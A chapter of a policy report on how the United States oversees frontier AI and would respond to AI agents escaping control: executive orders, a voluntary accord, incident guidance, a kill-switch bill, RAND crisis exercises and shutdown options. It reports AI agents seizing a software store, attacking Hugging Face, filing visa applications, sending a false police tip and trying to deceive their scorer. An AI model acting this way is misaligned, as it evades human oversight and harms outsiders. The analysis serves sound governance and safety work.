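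## The United States: from compulsory reporting to a voluntary accord

The United States has far more power over frontier AI than Britain or Australia, because most of the leading developers are American. For almost 15 months, an executive order also compelled these companies to report on their largest models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since relied on voluntary agreements, while warning companies that it expects them to report incidents promptly.

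### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order instructs government agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has already passed a law that allows them. For the rules on testing and reporting, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act is best known for letting the government require factories to fill its orders first, but it also lets officials demand information from industry, and the reporting duty depended on that power.

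A company had to tell the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). It also had to report the results of its safety tests and how it protected the model from theft. A group of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

A computing threshold is useful because a company knows before it starts training whether it will cross it. Crossing it is the kind of observable act to which Schelling thought rules should attach. But the amount of computing measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a company in 2026 could match a model that just reached the threshold in 2023 with an eighth of the computing, and would not have to report it.

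Biden used a different legal basis for foreign customers of American cloud companies. According to *House Document 118-75*, he relied on an existing national emergency over malicious hacking to require records and reports about foreigners who rent American computing power, including those who use it to train large models.

None of this allowed the government to stop a training run, so a company that reported an alarming test result could carry on. The order helped the government detect dangers but gave it little new power to act on them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He could do this alone, whereas repealing a statute would have required Congress.

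### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept the voluntary approach. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists developers' partnerships with CAISI among the existing building blocks of a safety system. Like AISI, the centre depends on developers' permission. It recently became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump has told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

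In spring 2026 the White House prepared to give the intelligence agencies a role as well. A draft executive order allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model before its release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

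On 2 June he privately signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, with the review cut to 30 days. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a procedure with several steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, helps develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
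- The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
- If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences.

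JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and other accounts describe the 30 days of government access as running up to the public release, but the order counts back from the release to trusted partners, which could come earlier. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA access for only a few hours would still comply.

The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised it for leaving companies free to release powerful systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out, however, that the order is voluntary in form but creates a lasting system for reviewing models. If Congress later made review compulsory, the tests and trained staff would already exist.

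For loss of control, a bigger weakness is that the NSA's tests concern hacking. A model that was only moderately good at hacking but very good at deceiving its overseers might never qualify. A review tied to release also comes too late for some of the danger, and would not necessarily have reached the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The order does not name CAISI, which has experience testing models for other dangers. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is only one of several bodies to be consulted.

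### The White House Accord

After the summer's incidents, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

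The accord is about a page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The accord begins by making every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each signatory then promises four "layers of controls and audits". Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates for these layers, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates.

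| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | The point at which a company must stop training or withdraw a model |
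| Internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether executives can overrule the team |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who approves the auditor, and how it should test |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

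The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They and Trump accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and the companies committed to the steps regardless.

The first layer is better suited to loss of control than the June order was, because it covers training as well as release and names the failure that occurred in July. Outside auditors could also notice problems that a company's own staff had learned to overlook.

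The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a claim from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for deceiving consumers, or a claim for misleading its investors. These claims would punish a false statement after the fact but would not stop a dangerous training run. A company could also keep all its promises and still lose control of a model.

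The government also does not choose the auditors or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Under the December timetable, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so they will largely write the standards themselves. The accord has the general principles that Myerson favoured, but its independent observers will report to the boards of the companies they observe.

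### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump told the group to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests.

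The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", so loss of control is at least on the agenda. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will oversee work on the accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

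The task force's leaders had already told companies that delayed notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October, saying that people wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat". He added that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had made as a reason to consider compulsory reporting.

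In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation. The obvious model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired, oversees it. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the six companies if they both define safety and judge whether they meet the definition. He wants a national laboratory to help set the tests, and wants organisations that use AI, public-interest groups and US allies to have a say.

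Unlike the accord, the brokers' body can fine its members and expel them from the industry, and federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body and keep training models.

### What counts as an incident

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

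The most useful part may be the definition of a "control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator had set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions are excluded, because someone did instruct the agent. By this definition, OpenAI's agents had already caused a control incident in June, when they took over the shared software store. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

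Several of the practices would have addressed specific failures of the summer. Companies should automatically shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones. People should verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Wijk and colleagues had to analyse the July attack with one of the models that had carried it out. Before restarting, a company should replay the incident to confirm that its new controls would have caught it. OpenAI restarted its tests three days after the store went offline, and the next day the agents found another way to communicate.

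National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a practice that federal security agencies call "training-safe recovery". After an incident during training, the company should avoid a fix that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect. At least as a matter of engineering, the agencies thus share part of Christiano's concern about penalties that teach models to cheat less visibly.

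The guidance has no scoring system for the severity of incidents, which the agencies left to future work, so two companies could report the same event very differently. Under the guidance, a company should first make any reports the law already requires, and may then volunteer further details to CAISSI and the NSA. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is addressed to developers, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October reached an outsider. His company sells help with such incidents, but the criticism is reasonable, because a hospital or a ministry needs to know how to recognise an agent in its own systems.

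Prompt reporting also depends on prompt detection, as it did in Australia. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company took 72 days to notice and then less than two weeks to tell the police.

Companies may also have reasons not to examine their failures too closely. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a candid report is as valuable to someone suing or prosecuting the company as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. In the National Law Review article, lawyers who advise businesses recommend conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the results keep their legal protection. They also expect courts to treat the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. This would give the guidance some force, but it would also make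 it legally riskier for a company to admit having ignored it.

### A threat without a stated penalty

Trump's officials are demanding prompt reports of a danger he does not seem to take very seriously. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported in December that he does not share the fear of AI escaping human control and maintains that development cannot be held back. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when Trump signed the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

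The US position has also changed often. Trump rejected one executive order in May and signed a weaker one 12 days later. In September he said the Department of Justice would watch the industry closely, and about two weeks later he endorsed self-policing. By mid-October his task force was threatening companies that reported late. A company deciding whether to disclose an incident has little basis for predicting what the government will do in six months.

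The task force has not announced what happens to a company that stays silent. Under Myerson's formula, the threat works only to the extent that silence is more likely to bring punishment than disclosure is. To illustrate, suppose an unreported incident has a 30% chance of coming to light, and the government punishes half of the companies it catches. Silence then carries a 15% risk of punishment. If prompt disclosure carries a 15% risk of an equally costly lawsuit, the threat gives the company no reason to report. A government that wants reports therefore has to protect companies that make them as well as threaten those that don't, and Australia plans to do both.

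Some threats remain credible even if the president is sceptical about an AI takeover. When a government website has been attacked, officials can punish a late report whatever they believe about superintelligence. The harder case would be a test result that seemed to justify halting a leading American model before it had harmed anyone. Trump would then have to accept lower growth and a smaller lead over China to prevent a disaster he considers unlikely. Companies and foreign governments have good reason to doubt that he would.

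### The argument about China

The administration's main reason for not slowing AI development is competition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, argues that America must lead the world in AI without burdening its innovators and must protect its technology from adversaries. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the most capable systems might soon be Chinese. Beijing could use them against the United States, and American law could not reach them if they escaped control.

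Critics answer this in different ways. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration can present any slowdown as dangerous by treating American technological primacy as a matter of national security. Wiblin, who supports slowing down, thinks China may already be stealing the weights of American models. If so, training a more capable American model also gives China one. He wants Congress to require companies to secure their models before training more powerful ones, and to tighten controls on chip exports, which he thinks would improve America's position in any negotiation. A third answer is that a lead in AI is worth having only if the leader can control the systems it builds.

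The administration's argument is fairly strong against a long halt by American companies alone, especially if Chinese developers are careless and only months behind. But it depends on disputed facts, including the size of the lead and how much theft has already eroded it. The argument is much weaker against reporting duties, audits and better security, which take little time compared with training a frontier model. Officials seem to accept this in part, since they themselves want reports and audits. However, Nguyen expects the task force to assess whether even the industry's own standards would harm America's position against China, so the same argument could be used to weaken modest measures too.

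### What could compel a halt today

Congress has never passed a law designed to let federal officials stop a company from training or running a dangerous AI model. An administration that wanted to do so would have to adapt laws written for other purposes:

- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can demand information, put its own contracts first and direct the supply of scarce materials. A president might try to divert computing power away from a dangerous project, but that would be a novel use of the Act.
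- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad. It suits foreign customers of American data centres much better than an American company that has lost control of its own agents.
- The Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities in a war or under threat of war. This might cover disconnecting a data centre, but Congress wrote the power long before the internet, and its application to AI is untested.
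- Under computer crime law, prosecutors and victims can go to court over a break-in. The main offences require intent, which is hard to show if an agent acted without instructions and its developer did not know.

The Supreme Court has limited what presidents can do without authorization from Congress. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep them working during the Korean War, and the court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so. The case suggests that a president who ordered a data centre to shut down without such authorization might eventually lose in court. But the order might stay in force for a few weeks, which could be long enough to contain an incident, and a company facing public anger might prefer not to sue.

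The government also has considerable informal influence. The companies want federal contracts, export permissions and the president's goodwill, and according to Platformer the administration has already made limits on models' cyber abilities a condition of release. Such pressure works best on an undecided company and cannot be relied on to sway one that is convinced its model is safe. Officials would also have to improvise while the agents were still running.

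### What Congress could pass

In September 2025 two senators, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act to fill part of this gap. It would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. The bill reuses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order. Developers above it would have to take part and hand over information about their models on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and penalties would start at $1 million a day.

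A leading company could afford such a fine, which would total $30 million over a month, so the ban on deployment matters more. The ban would give the government a power over releases that it now lacks. But it would not stop a company from using a model internally, and several of the summer's incidents began with internal use. Compulsory access to information could help officials notice the danger in those cases.

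The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such a law. According to Wiblin, the Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, so an AI bill supported by every Democrat would also need four Republicans. Finding four seems achievable, because Hawley and two other Republican senators, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, have led efforts to act on AI.

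Trump could then veto the bill. To override him, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts that strong rules could win that many votes now. He guesses that it would take another demonstration of the danger at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic.

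Some weaker measures might pass anyway. Wiblin, an advocate, estimates that better protection of model weights could attract 70 or more senators, and he sees signs of wide support for whistleblower protection, reports of incidents to Congress and "kill switches". Members could also attach money for CAISSI to a spending or defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto. Congress could also hold hearings without the president's approval and question company staff under oath about matters that outsiders have not been able to examine, including how agents took over part of OpenAI's systems. Wiblin does not expect these measures to be enough.

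A federal law could also weaken existing rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The same week, OpenAI published a blueprint proposing "reverse federalism," in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The effect of such a law on safety would depend mostly on whether it copied the strictest state laws or the most lenient ones.

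Experts were pessimistic about legislation even before Trump's policy took shape. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its views between them. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts on AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harm. They doubted that most were desirable or feasible, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They were most hopeful about incentives to find and disclose risks and about voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and restrictions on who may develop AI came last. The panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years.

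These answers give only limited support to the administration's choice of voluntary standards and disclosure. A measure can be feasible because it requires little of anyone, and the panel was not very optimistic even about its two favourites. The experts also answered well over a year before the Hugging Face attack, when Congress was less inclined to act, so their doubts about feasibility may now be out of date. Supporters of a strict law still have to answer the experts' doubts about whether strict rules are desirable, which do not depend on the party balance in the Senate.

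### California's emergency powers

Romanosky and colleagues suggested that progress might depend on the states, and California is now attempting what the federal government has declined to do. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened in September. Random Lengths News, a Los Angeles-area newspaper, reports that under the recommendations the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

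Under the accord, companies agree on their own standards and choose their own auditors, and nobody outside can order them to stop. California has already passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. Its proposals would add public standards and an authority that could act on auditors' findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a state order would apply to several of the companies most likely to need one, whereas Australia and Britain can only threaten to close their markets to them.

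An emergency order would still be hard to use. Someone would have to define what counts as an emergency and notice one quickly, and the state has no agency comparable to the NSA or AISI. A company might run the model in another state or country, where California's officials could penalise the company but could not enter the data centre. The proposed cap on self-improvement requires a measurement that nobody has made reliably, not even METR with its access to Anthropic's internal data.

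The proposals also need legislation, and Newsom's successor will have to take them up after he leaves office in January 2027. The federal government may then try to block them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states whose laws they find onerous, as Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* describes. The Department of Justice has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration would need the courts or Congress to do so. In the meantime, a company that received a shutdown order from California could ask a federal judge to suspend it, perhaps with the federal government's support.

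## Exercises for an AI emergency

No government is publicly known to have faced AI agents that their developer could not switch off, so the best evidence of how officials would cope comes from exercises. RAND has run a series of them called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that matches people at every intellectual task. RAND's researchers expect the US government to deal with such systems mainly by reacting to particular crises rather than by making policy in advance. They designed the exercises to learn what preparations the government would wish it had made when a crisis came.

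### The Robot Insurgency scenario

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a loss-of-control scenario that RAND calls the Robot Insurgency. Over two months starting in spring 2025, four groups played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level meeting that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run took two hours and required no preparation, so RAND could easily repeat it with different people.

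The story has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

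The 50 participants were 17 current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only in the fourth run were all the players officials. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people think the government lacks than of how a real cabinet would behave. They are not evidence of how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario and told the players in the second turn that AI agents were to blame.

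In the first turn, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
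- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks.

The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. If it wrongly blamed China, it might start a war with the country whose cooperation it needed most, while the agents kept spreading.

The players therefore looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating data centres might not meet that standard, however. In every run, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and those defensive systems would need data centres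 too.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. They asked for rules of engagement and a way to understand the agents' goals. Two groups also discussed the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying potentially dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis.

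### Detecting and attributing an attack

Nobody has experienced an AI emergency, but officials already prepare for terrorist attacks and pandemics without knowing their exact form or timing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an earlier study of the US government's readiness, draws on that planning. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends three capacities for the government: noticing and understanding new AI risks (situational awareness), changing the rules quickly when the risks change (policy agility), and limiting the damage once something has gone wrong (incident response).

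Situational awareness is weak from the start because no US agency clearly has the job of watching for escaped AI systems. CAISI tests models and CISA helps protect networks, but RAND's players noted that the government has little access to information about how AI is behaving on private networks, so it would depend on the networks' owners for it.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and developers do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Anyone can modify an open-weight model and run it where nobody is monitoring it. CNAS wanted CAISSI to lead the government's work on AI risks, with enough funding.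 It also wanted officials to plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate, because it expected openness to become more costly for companies.

The FBI normally leads the investigation of a cyberattack, and the intelligence agencies assess whether a foreign state was behind it. Both are used to looking for a person or a government. If AI agents were involved, both would also have to work out whose model was used, whether anyone had directed it and whether the attack was an accident. RAND's players thought the government needed to get much better at analysing AI models quickly, and many pointed out that most of the experts work for private companies.

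Asking those companies for help is sensible but awkward, because one of them may have lost control of the agents without knowing it. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents, even though it had their records. RAND's players learned the truth one week into the scenario, but a real committee might have to act without ever being sure.

### Deciding without a plan

The Principals Committee can recommend a response, but the president has to choose one. RAND's players often lacked the information to compare their options. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but doubted that the government could shut down either those machines or all of them. They also had no estimate of the economic and social harm their emergency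 measures would cause.

A committee also needs to know when to treat an incident as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this, and AI companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a problem. CNAS proposed contingency plans for particular scenarios and a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House's science office. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is the nearest equivalent to that group, but its immediate task is to recommend policy, which is very different from directing a response.

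The players also lacked some of the authority they needed, because companies own most of the machines and data centres they wanted to shut down. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of that authority. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order through CISA if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. The secretary could also act if a system's unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the order could require a company to limit access to the system, reduce its computing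 power, disable one of its abilities or shut it down. The company would carry out the order itself, because officials would have no direct access to its servers. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill would not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, whereas RAND's fictional agents spread around the world in about a week. In late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

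Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a real emergency. He told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might also do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, since RAND's players could not tell which systems to switch off. But the bill would also require companies to keep a working way to shut down their models, which they could use without waiting for an order. A supporter pointed out in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that no law currently guarantees they have one.

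For now, officials have to improvise with other powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The bill's sponsors described this as shutting the models down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Export controls can cut off customers, but they would not affect agents already running on other people's machines.

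### Containing a system that has spread

A developer can usually contain a small incident alone, but no single US body is clearly in charge of stopping agents that have spread across many companies' machines. Somani and colleagues think ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

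*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of containment, which differ in how much infrastructure people have to restrict. It also distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as when automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene.

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
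|---|---|---|
| 0: measures affecting at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, defensive AI | Automatic shut-offs, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

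The measures against accidents are mostly circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. An adversarial system may adapt to each measure, so people would have to authorise stronger steps one at a time and keep them in place until they confirmed the threat was gone. The July attack would have needed only Class 0 measures, because it faded when most of the agents' runs ended.

The scheme would be hard to apply during a real incident. Officials would have to know whether a system was resisting them, and RAND's players had great trouble even identifying the attacker. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He says a Class 2 shutdown requires extremely high confidence, but accepts that officials may not reach it quickly.

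Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND exercise, has examined some of the most drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three that the United States could in theory use quickly, worldwide and without other countries' help:

- Nuclear explosions in space would produce electromagnetic pulses that might destroy computers on the ground. Their effect on shielded equipment is very uncertain, they could do immense damage to power supplies, and other nuclear states might mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack.
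- A global internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably remain incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes in so many countries.
- Specialised AI tools could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. This would be more precise, but the tools are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that the existing options are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that poses an imminent catastrophic threat and has spread or will soon spread around the world. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and considers prevention most important. He does not assess local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which might still work if people acted early.

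### Why costly measures are hard to promise

The side effects of a drastic measure also make it hard to believe that a government would use it. Suppose a wide network shutdown would cost $500 billion and prevent a disaster costing $5 trillion. A government that compared expected costs would order the shutdown only if it put the chance of disaster above 10%. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20%. But a shutdown is most likely to work early in a crisis, when officials have the least evidence that a disaster is coming.

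Preparation can lower the threshold. If good backups reduced the cost of the shutdown to $100 billion, the government should act at 2%, or at 4% if the shutdown worked only half the time. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument without the numbers. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power. Schelling argued that dividing a large threat into smaller ones makes it more credible. For the same reason, a plan to disconnect one data centre and then, if necessary, a region would be more credible than one that offers only a national shutdown.

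Gruetzemacher thinks credible containment might even deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. This is speculative, because it assumes the system would weigh the risk of failure and decide not to try. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive the scorer they feared.

### Restoring what the response shut down

Restoring services too soon could undo the containment. If the rogue system was only dormant, reconnecting the networks might give it back its resources. People would therefore have to remove it, or at least make sure it could do no harm, while hospitals and food suppliers waited. The longer this took, the more damage the shutdown would do.

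The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping American society withstand disasters. Gruetzemacher says it is unclear to the public how well its plans would work if critical infrastructure were lost across the country. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he reports that no state has acted on their findings.

RAND's players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. Players in one run realised that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications too, and asked for a separate, secure communications system. Without one, officials might be unable to coordinate even a good plan.

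CNAS also recommends that companies and experts help CISA update its incident response playbooks, and that the government rehearse regularly with companies and non-profits and review each incident afterwards. Preparing responders this way would be inexpensive compared with rebuilding infrastructure. It would also address one of the main problems in RAND's exercises, where the players had to invent procedures during the crisis.

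### What to pay for beforehand

The right preparations depend partly on whether people could regain control after losing it. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. His "impossible" category is broader than the strict loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe, because it includes futures in which people survive but never regain control.

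Response plans, shut-off mechanisms, trained staff and backups are worth funding for cases where people could still regain control, even at great cost. A response plan would be worthless if they could not, so the money has to go into preventing that situation. One way is to change the physical systems an AI system would depend on, so that recovery stays possible, however expensive. For example, robots could stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical shut-offs that nobody could override by computer. Such measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around.

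Gruetzemacher argues that such work is politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of a single shut-off switch, but he also wants experts to compile and maintain an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible. He is unsure which organisations could manage such a large project, and a capable system might exploit any omission from the list.

### China's emergency plan
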